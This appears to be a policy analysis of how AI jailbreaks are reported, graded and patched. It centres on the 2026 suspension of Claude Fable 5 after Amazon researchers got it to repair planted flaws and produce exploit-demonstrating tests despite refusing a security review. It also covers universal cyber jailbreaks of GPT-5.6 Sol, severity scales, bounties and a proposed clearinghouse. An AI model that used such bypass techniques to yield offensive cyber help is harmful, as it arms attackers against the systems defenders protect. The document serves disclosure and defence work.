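Barton-Cooper received an automated reply when he reported a chemical weapons jailbreak. In June 2026, a report about what looks like a much milder technique led to Anthropic's newest model being taken offline worldwide.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says that only the most skilled human experts are better than Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using its models in cyber defence. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the staff working on its cyber safeguards, and it set the classifiers to block an unusually wide range of requests that were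 probably harmless.

### Two findings and a government order

Someone known online as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed publicly to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic said the technique was not a jailbreak because it had left the classifiers running. If Anthropic was right, an attacker who copied the technique gained little. The dispute depends on whether the technique produced any answer that the classifiers are meant to block.

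In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", and a reader's comment under his post credited Pliny. A different finding alarmed the US government. Researchers at Amazon had written a private report on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It is unclear how the report reached officials, as Anthropic says only that the government "became aware" of it. According to *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5*, The Executive Brief's summary of a podcast, Anthropic had asked Amazon to review the models before their release.

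On Friday, June 12, at 5:21pm Washington time, Anthropic received an order that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order was an export control from the Department of Commerce, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a short message every minute, stopped getting answers at 9:59pm, about four and a half hours after the order arrived.

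The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic said that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer.

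### What the Amazon researchers did

Most of what the public knows about the report comes from Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who objects to NDAs. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her.

Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to repair the code. It took the researchers several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

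Moussouris denies that this bypassed anything. Programmers who defend systems find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she considers help with this work the most valuable thing a model can give them. Anthropic calls it a minor bypass that affected only probably harmless requests within the safety margin.

The scripts are harder to classify. According to Anthropic, the model produced code in one case that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing patches. Anthropic and Moussouris may well be describing the same output, because a good test of a security patch tries the attack the patch is supposed to stop. The same script would show that the attack works on an unpatched system.

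In a later post about its safeguards, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four groups. It prohibits some work, such as writing ransomware, and also blocks high-risk dual-use work, including developing exploits, testing systems by attacking them, and hunting for software bug bounties. Low-risk dual-use work, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, is often allowed, though a large part of it falls within the safety margin. The classifiers should not block benign work, such as debugging or fixing flaws that are simple or already known.

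The Amazon experiment includes work from at least three of these groups. Repairing known flaws is benign, finding them is low-risk, and writing exploit code is high-risk by Anthropic's definition. Anthropic nevertheless says the technique involved only routine defensive work. That is a reasonable description of most of the experiment, but less so of the exploit code. The June 12 statement did not mention this code, but the fuller June 30 account did.

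### How serious was it?

Anthropic mainly argues that weaker models could do the same. It says Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, found the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested could also produce the one exploit demonstration, and it names eight of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. These results come from Anthropic's own tests, but they are plausible because many of the vulnerabilities were already public and Anthropic describes those it saw demonstrated as simple.

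However, a test on easy flaws cannot distinguish a strong model from a weak one. If any recent model can find all ten flaws in a test, a jailbroken Fable 5 and Haiku will both score ten out of ten, even if Fable 5 could also find a harder flaw that everyone else had missed. Anthropic's comparison therefore shows that the researchers' results gave an attacker nothing new, but not what the technique could do with harder code.

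Moussouris's argument makes this gap more important. She says that removing the capability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. If so, asking for a repair should also work on code with a flaw that only Mythos 5 could recognise, and the repair would reveal where the flaw is. Anthropic says it wants to keep that kind of discovery away from attackers. Moussouris would still allow such requests, partly because she expects foreign and downloadable models to match Fable 5 within months. She therefore argues that the benefit to defenders outweighs the risk, which could be true even if the technique unlocks a lot of capability.

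A better test would use code with flaws that Mythos 5 finds and other public models miss. The testers would ask the original Fable 5 to repair that code, then count the flaws it fixed. If it fixed almost none, Anthropic would be right to call the jailbreak minor.

The government and Amazon presumably took the finding more seriously, but neither seems to have published its reasons. Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, does not discuss the report in her post *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. She writes that the guardrails' most important purpose is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research", and that Amazon's testers helped improve them. Amazon sells access to Fable 5, so it had commercial reasons to want the model back and to sound reassuring about it.

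Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives the simplest explanation of the order: a model that can be tricked into offensive hacking is a danger to national security in the wrong hands. But Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order, given the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, according to CyberScoop. Willison quotes an Axios source close to the administration's thinking, who said the solution might be a change of attitude after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy." One anonymous remark is weak evidence of a motive, but it suggests that the technical facts may not have been the only consideration.

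Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues hadn't read the report. Their letter is good evidence that defenders valued the model, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the technique was.

### The patch and the return

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new classifier for the behaviour in the report. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the export controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

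Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may yield some information, but too little to help an attacker. It says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Only Anthropic has reported CAISI's view publicly. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the order is harder to explain as a response to a technical weakness.

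When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find every vulnerability in the Amazon report, so an attacker who repeats the experiment may get much the same help from the older model. The patch protects people only to the extent that the technique would have worked on harder flaws, and Anthropic's comparison doesn't show whether it would have.

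The classifier's drawback is more certain. It now flags more harmless requests, although Anthropic does not say how many. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was right about the second point. The 99% figure does not necessarily refute the first, because it covers the specific technique in the report and there are many ordinary ways to ask a programmer for a repair. After the model's return, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that obstruct defenders and waste computing power.

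### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. In early July it published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

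A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same (0) | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability (0) | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
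| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (0) | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Two of the axes are easy to confuse. Capability gain measures whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a beginner. Ease of weaponisation measures how much skill with language models an attacker needs once they have the recipe. A jailbreak that produces excellent exploits after 300 careful attempts scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Its capability gain score also falls if many of the outputs are wrong and only an expert can pick out the good ones.

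If capability gain is zero, the grader stops and records CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. The final level can be higher than the provisional one but not lower. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it, including a single output that is dangerous enough on its own, a weakness that will take a long time to patch, or a combination with other unpatched jailbreaks.

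The scale adds these factors together, although risk depends on how likely an attack is multiplied by how much harm it does. Addition works because Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. If each point on any axis tripled the risk, for example, two more points would multiply it by nine, whichever axes they came from. A score of zero would multiply the risk by one, leaving it unchanged. The scale therefore needs the special rule for zero capability gain, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities should count as no added risk, however easy it is to use.

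Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic gave examples for both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, rates CJS-0 if it comes straight from ordinary tutorials.

### Log4Shell on the scale

Anthropic's Log4Shell example compares a jailbroken model that finds the vulnerability in December 2021, before any other tool could, with one that finds it today.

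Suppose that in 2021 the technique works only on this vulnerability and that a trusted finder reports it confidentially. Breadth and discoverability are then both 0. Capability gain is high, perhaps the full 4, and the only other points come from ease of weaponisation. The total could be fairly modest even though the flaw exposed a huge number of systems. The grader can correct this by raising the level, and the first reason Anthropic gives for doing so is an output such as a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software. The final level then depends more on the grader's judgement than on the sum.

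If the finder posts the technique online instead, discoverability goes from 0 to its maximum, which raises the total even though the model's answer hasn't changed.

Every scanner detects Log4Shell today, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is on every hacking forum and works the first time.

### Problems with the scale

Under the CJS initiative, the developer still grades reports about its own model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the initiative but want independent appeals. The rule against lowering a level prevents a developer from calculating a high score and then reducing it, but the developer can still give capability gain a low score at the start. If it scores this axis at zero, it never has to consider the others.

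A moderate disagreement over capability gain, the first axis, could move the Amazon finding up by several levels. On Anthropic's account of the facts, capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0. But an independent grader might decide that the technique would reveal some flaws other models miss, and give it a 2. The grader would then score the other axes. Breadth would be fairly high because the technique works on many pieces of code, but the manual steps would keep ease of weaponisation down. Discoverability could get full marks because asking for a repair is such an obvious thing to try.

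A finding can also lose severity without a patch, because the scale measures capability gain against whatever tools are available at the time of grading. This is sensible for Log4Shell, but more troubling when the other tools are competitors' models. If one company releases a strong hacking model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of its rivals' models get lower scores, since attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Each company can then cite the others' models to argue that jailbreaks of its own are less severe. CJS measures how much one more jailbreak adds to the danger, so a low score may only mean that the public is already exposed.

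The discoverability axis gives a technique zero if its finder reports it privately and the maximum if the finder publishes it. This makes sense for deciding what to patch first, because a public technique will reach attackers sooner. But a bounty tied to the CJS level would pay finders more for publishing, which the bounty is supposed to prevent. A developer that wants to use the scale for rewards could grade every technique as if it were already public.

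The axis's criteria can also conflict. A technique scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it gets the maximum score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. The Amazon technique arguably met both conditions. The second should take priority, because one reporter's silence does little to stop others from finding an obvious technique.

CJS has no axis for the number of models a technique works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI, describes a rival score that does:

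JEF = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*S* + 0.3*D*)

Here *V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* the share of models, *S* the share of subjects it works on, and *D* a measure of the outputs. Each runs from 0 to 1. A jailbreak with *S* and *D* both at 0.5 scores 7 if it works on every model from five vendors, and about 3.5 if it works on only one of 31 models. The formula would rank techniques that threaten the whole industry higher, but it has no separate term for what an attacker could do without the jailbreak. It could therefore rate a widespread jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new above a narrow one that does.

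In late November 2026, Anthropic still described CJS on its page as an early draft. The company has promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks.

### Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it much more transparent than the usual programme. Anyone can submit without an NDA and publish at an agreed time. Submitters can also report the same jailbreak to other affected developers, which participants in the biology bounty can't safely do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, because the government order gave Anthropic an urgent reason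 to show that it handled cyber reports well. The channel's opening at the time of the model's return supports their explanation.

The channel pays nothing. The researcher in the earlier example valued immediate publication at $8,000 and publication after an embargo at $4,000, so reporting here would cost her $4,000. She might still report to protect the public or to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Like a small bounty, the channel may bring in jailbreaks that people found by accident, but it gives people little reason to search for more.

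Anthropic has set up a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock. It also keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. After receiving a report, it could search those records for earlier uses of the same technique. A company whose software runs on its customers' own machines usually can't do this. Even a rough count of those earlier uses would be better evidence of hostile rediscovery than duplicate rates from software bounties.

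A report made through the channel may reach the US government, because Anthropic has promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response. This promise makes another surprise like the Amazon report less likely, but it may also put off researchers who don't want a modest finding to lead to another ban. A shared severity scale could reassure them if officials used it.

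Anthropic does not seem to have published how many reports the channel has received, how it graded them or what it fixed.

### The universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, on July 9. The universal jailbreak AISI found for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

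AISI also tested GPT-5.6 before its launch. According to a blog post about OpenAI's safety report by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours. OpenAI acted on the ones AISI reported, and AISI expected there were more. This is probably the finding that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned in August.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company generally responds to reported jailbreaks by reproducing them, putting a defence in place and testing again. It also describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. AISI's success suggests that skilled people were still worth paying to look for jailbreaks, though it doesn't prove that the automated search failed, because some of the search may have taken place after AISI's tests.

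Repeated rounds of testing give better information about a patch than a single percentage. If OpenAI patched the reported jailbreaks between rounds, AISI was retesting the repaired system as an experienced attacker, and the patches did not keep it out. Anthropic's 99% figure doesn't come from this kind of test, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's patch was better.

AISI's testers are experts, and Penligent warns that the public evidence does not show that an ordinary ChatGPT user can reproduce their attacks. OpenAI says the released safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. Like Anthropic, it accepts that this inconveniences harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

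### Comparing the two cases

A narrow technique on Fable 5 led to an 18-day suspension, while universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol led to repairs before an ordinary launch. The cases differ in too many ways to show that the US government treated Anthropic unfairly, or that it is safer for a developer to have its jailbreaks found before release than after, though both are plausible. A government body reported the OpenAI jailbreaks directly to the developer, whereas the Amazon report reached officials by an unknown route. Anthropic was also advertising a model with exceptional hacking skills, while OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on well-defended targets without human help.

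These cases are also unusual. Outsiders know about them because a government order shut down a famous product and because OpenAI chose to describe its testing. Developers may have received hundreds of other jailbreak reports in 2026 and quietly patched, rejected or ignored them. One suspension shows that a narrow finding can have enormous consequences, but we can't estimate how often that happens without knowing the total number of reports.

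The Fable 5 case shows how fast a developer can work. Anthropic trained a new classifier, had it tested and got government approval within 18 days, while Google usually gives developers 90 days to fix a software flaw. Few developers will have as strong a reason to hurry, so 18 days is a poor estimate of how long a normal patch takes. But a developer that asks for a 90-day embargo on a similar jailbreak should have to explain why it needs five times as long.

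## Shared reporting channels across developers

The classifier Anthropic trained after the Amazon report protects only Fable 5. If a technique works on several companies' models, a patch by one company leaves the other companies' models exposed, and those companies may not know they have anything to fix. Attacks that broke the best-defended model in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest often worked on the other models too.

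Someone who finds a jailbreak in one model may not know whether it works on others. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute, quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, points out that such a person isn't checking every other vendor for the same weakness. A finder who does know has to tell each company separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. A finder who has signed an NDA may not be free to tell the other companies.

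The developer that gets the report could pass it on, but has little commercial reason to help its rivals. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Such sharing would mostly happen in private, so there may be more of it than outsiders can see.

### A standard report and a coordination centre

In 2024 Cattell and colleagues proposed a process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, so developers would first have to publish what each model is for and what it should not do. Software would try to reproduce each reported flaw, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

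A jailbreak report should describe the method and not just one bad answer. With a spam filter, for example, telling the vendor that it missed one email is of little use, because everybody expects it to miss some. A report that describes an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable.

Hundreds of people tried the process at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024. They received a description of the model's intent and scope and had to submit statistically valid reports. A panel ruled on disputes. Longpre and colleagues take this as evidence that the process can work on a large scale, but the event didn't test whether rival companies would act on a shared report.

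In March 2025, Longpre and Appel announced a broader plan in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors. Finders would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, gives the time, explains how to reproduce the flaw and names the policy it violates. Developers would accept reports about safety as well as security, allow anonymous reports, and stay in touch with finders during the repair. Many companies offer only an email address, which can't easily support this process.

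The plan also includes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw. That might include the model's developer and companies that host the model or build products on it. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the embargo and handle requests to extend it. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), it would also keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them. The authors planned to build a prototype website for reports and were discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners.

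### How FLARE-AI works

The website became FLARE-AI, a free, open-source tool released on July 1, 2026. Its designers began by comparing 12 existing channels run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three channels accepted anonymous reports. Developers said they needed the model's version and the product through which the finder had used it, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, which affects how urgent the repair is.

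FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For a newly found jailbreak, the answers are usually no, yes and no, and the tool then treats it as a vulnerability. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the tool rejects the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

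Longpre and colleagues list six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, its effects and the time. Contact details are optional. The longest version of the form has 30 fields, which cover matters such as:

- the steps that reproduce the flaw, and how often they work
- a session identifier, with which the developer can find the conversation in its logs
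- files of evidence, each with a short explanation
- whether the flaw is already public, and when the finder intends to publish

Including the success rate and the session identifier in a jailbreak report is worth the extra minute. Without them, a developer that tries the prompt five times and sees five refusals may conclude that the report is false.

FLARE-AI turns the finder's answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. It suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw, and the finder chooses which of them get the report. She can also download the file and send it herself. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy.

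A researcher can report a jailbreak to CERT/CC through VINCE, its system for coordinating software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC specialists review the report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that use their models. They can also publish a notice. A notice is less useful for a jailbreak than for a software flaw, since customers usually have no update to install, but it could warn a company whose product relies on the model.

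Sending a report to CERT/CC is different from sending it to three developers at once, because the three developers might each propose a different embargo. FLARE-AI can tell them all when the finder plans to publish, but it doesn't negotiate a date.

### Tests and uptake

Between June and August 2025, the designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. Some of the terms confused them, and they wanted to be able to answer "unknown" and to explain the files they uploaded, so the designers made these changes.

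Other problems are harder to fix with a better form. Academic researchers weren't sure whether to select every affected model individually when a flaw appeared in several, which is the situation a shared channel is for. Security researchers warned that people could flood the system with reports whose prompts differ by only a few words. They suggested comparing reports by meaning, but Longpre and colleagues don't include such a check among the major design changes they describe.

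These sessions helped make the form usable, but they don't show that it produces more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research.

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it was released. It lets a finder choose among dozens of recipients, but Zhu and colleagues wrote that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. Several organisations have promised to connect to it. Its makers don't seem to have published how many reports people have sent, or whether any led to a patch.

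Because a report is easy to send to many places, wider use could burden the recipients. If checking costs $800 per valid report, as in the earlier example of a single developer, 12 recipients who each check the same reports would together spend $9,600 per valid report. A central body that checked each report once would spend $800. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, an Argentine news article about FLARE-AI, mentions specialists who expect that filtering out irrelevant reports will be a challenge and think the tool needs the support of bodies with enough authority to validate cases.

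### Other ways of sharing jailbreaks

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, have agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If a participant in Anthropic's biology bounty found a jailbreak that also worked on Google's models, Anthropic could warn Google through the Forum even though the participant couldn't safely do so herself.

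But the finder can't make this happen and may never learn whether it did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks members share through it, if any. Reports shared under the agreement also may not reach developers that aren't members.

Mozilla's 0DIN programme buys findings about many companies' models. CyberSecTools' *0DIN AI Bug Bounty*, an entry in a directory of security products, lists these rewards:

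| Severity | Reward | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $500 | Getting past a refusal, or an unsafe answer to a single prompt |
| Medium | $2,500 | Attacks over several turns, or ones that work on several models |
| High | $5,000 | Extracting training data, or misusing an agent's tools |
| Severe | $15,000 | Running code on a remote system, or chains of jailbreaks |

At these prices, someone with a universal jailbreak for biology would usually earn more by applying to Anthropic, which pays up to $35,000, and signing its NDA. So the most dangerous techniques may go to a single developer, while 0DIN receives less dangerous ones. The comparison isn't exact, because 0DIN's $2,500 also covers techniques that no developer would pay $35,000 for.

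0DIN turns the jailbreaks it buys into security tests and detection tools for corporate customers, so it has income that doesn't depend on the developers whose models it criticises. This also gives it a reason to prefer jailbreaks that remain useful for testing, which may not be the ones that most need a quick patch. If customers received tests based on a jailbreak before developers had patched it, more people could leak it.

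Developers can also learn about a weakness from a shared test that doesn't publish the attack. MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that anyone can download. They first sent each model 264 plain requests in 11 categories of harm, then disguised the same requests with 12 known jailbreak techniques. They left one technique out of the results because of a problem with the automatic judges.

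The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. The rise was much larger for the three smaller models, averaging about 21 percentage points. The five larger models hardly changed on average when each is weighted equally. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones, perhaps because they recognised the style of a jailbreak or failed to understand the request.

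Maple and colleagues withhold the prompts, templates and code, but let authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the evidence. They also consulted industry partners before releasing the results. Their approach is a sensible way to compare models on old techniques, but developers won't learn about new ones from it, because the team collects attacks from published work and community submissions and doesn't develop its own.

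Independent evaluators can warn several developers too. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats universal jailbreaks like security vulnerabilities, so the organisation tells developers about them before it tells the public. It does this only for flaws that have a feasible technical fix. Transluce therefore seems to think that at least the most serious jailbreaks can be fixed individually.

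US federal initiatives call for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and Carnegie Mellon University expects that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could be part of its reporting chain. It is unclear whether the clearinghouse will handle jailbreaks. Its stated purpose is finding, validating and repairing vulnerabilities, which could mean mainly the software flaws that AI systems find. A bill that El Destape describes is closer to the 2025 proposal. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, write standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database.

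### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse

None of these arrangements takes an outsider's report, judges it independently, warns every affected developer and pays the finder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would do all four.

A shared channel would accept reports year-round from users and researchers whose identity it had checked. It would grade them by a rubric written with input from all the leading developers, and would ask outside specialists whether the model's answers were really dangerous. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish, pay the finder from a fund provided by the developers, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

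Suppose a researcher finds a role-play technique that gets developer A's model to answer dangerous biology questions. She sends the clearinghouse her prompts and success rate. She has tried the technique only on A's model, but the clearinghouse has permission to test other developers' models too. It runs the technique 20 times on each model, including A's. The technique works 14 times on A's model, 9 times on B's and once on C's.

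Developer C needs the warning too, even though it might dismiss a single success as a fluke. If the true success rate is 5%, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A biologist confirms that the answers are accurate, and the clearinghouse grades the jailbreak as severe. On the fifth day, the clearinghouse notifies all three companies and a government body, and sets a 45-day embargo.

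A has a patch ready in 10 days. It gives the clearinghouse 500 variants it generated for training, and B uses them to finish its patch in 25 days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this kind of exchange, with the clearinghouse hosting the shared data. C disputes the grade and does nothing.

When the embargo ends, the researcher receives her reward and publishes a general description of the technique, but keeps the prompts and the dangerous answers confidential. The clearinghouse reports that A fixed the vulnerability in 10 days and B in 25, and that C's model is still vulnerable. If she had joined A's private bounty instead, B and C might never have heard about the technique, and the public wouldn't have known it existed.

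### Objections to the clearinghouse

A collection of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk for any system that centralises reports, and FLARE-AI reduces it by not storing the reports. A clearinghouse can't do this because it needs the prompts for grading and testing patches.

The number of unpatched jailbreaks in the clearinghouse's files would depend on how fast developers repair them. If four reports arrive each month and the average repair takes two months, the clearinghouse would hold about eight at any time. Halving the repair time would halve that number. The clearinghouse could also delete dangerous answers once specialists had graded them, and keep the prompts on computers with no internet connection.

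A stolen jailbreak for the best-defended models would be worth far more to a thief than one for the weakest models, where universal jailbreaks are so easy to find that hardly anyone would need to steal one. Many jailbreaks for the best-defended models would also work on weaker ones. The clearinghouse should therefore protect reports of these jailbreaks most carefully, and might keep no copy of the prompts after testing, leaving them only with the finder and the affected developers.

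Developers may also refuse to take part. Those with the strongest safeguards have the least to gain, because attacks on weaker models seldom work on theirs, while reports about their own models would often help competitors. Developers with weak safeguards would gain the most information but may be the least interested in acting on it. Many developers helped design FLARE-AI, which is encouraging, but advising on a form commits them to very little.

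Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to announce that they will join a shared severity framework if their competitors do. The same kind of promise could work for the clearinghouse, since no company would have to expose its failures while its rivals kept theirs secret. But every company can then wait for another to join first.

A clearinghouse can send a warning to a developer that hasn't joined. If the developer ignores a warning about a biological jailbreak, the clearinghouse could publish only that the developer had received a severe report and hadn't fixed the problem, because publishing the technique would be too dangerous. Customers and regulators could act on this, and attackers would learn little more than that the model has a weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say what should happen to a developer like C, and a working clearinghouse would need a rule for it.

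An embargo becomes riskier as a clearinghouse includes more developers, because more people know the secret and, if the clearinghouse waits for every developer to produce a patch, they have to keep it for longer. Suppose each developer takes 20 days on average, and has the same chance of finishing on each day until it does. The slowest of three developers then takes about 37 days on average, and the slowest of five takes about 46. A fixed deadline limits the wait, though some developers may not have a patch by then.

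The clearinghouse can also limit what it sends to each recipient. Developers need the prompts, but a government body may need only the severity grade, the names of the affected models and the expected date of a fix. Some developers may still decline to take part for fear of a suspension like Fable 5's, unless officials agree in advance on how they will use the grades.

If the clearinghouse received 1,000 reports a year, spent $200 checking each, and paid $35,000 for each of the best 20, it would cost $900,000 a year, or $150,000 for each of six developers, before managers' salaries and secure computers. Leading AI companies could easily afford this, but the payment arrangement would affect their behavior.

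If only the affected developers shared the cost of a reward, A, B and C would each pay about $11,700. C would then have another reason to argue that one success in 20 doesn't count, and if it won, A and B would each pay $17,500. An equal annual fee removes this incentive. But the clearinghouse would still depend on the companies it grades, and a large member could threaten to leave after a harsh decision. Multi-year contracts and some public funding would each weaken that threat.
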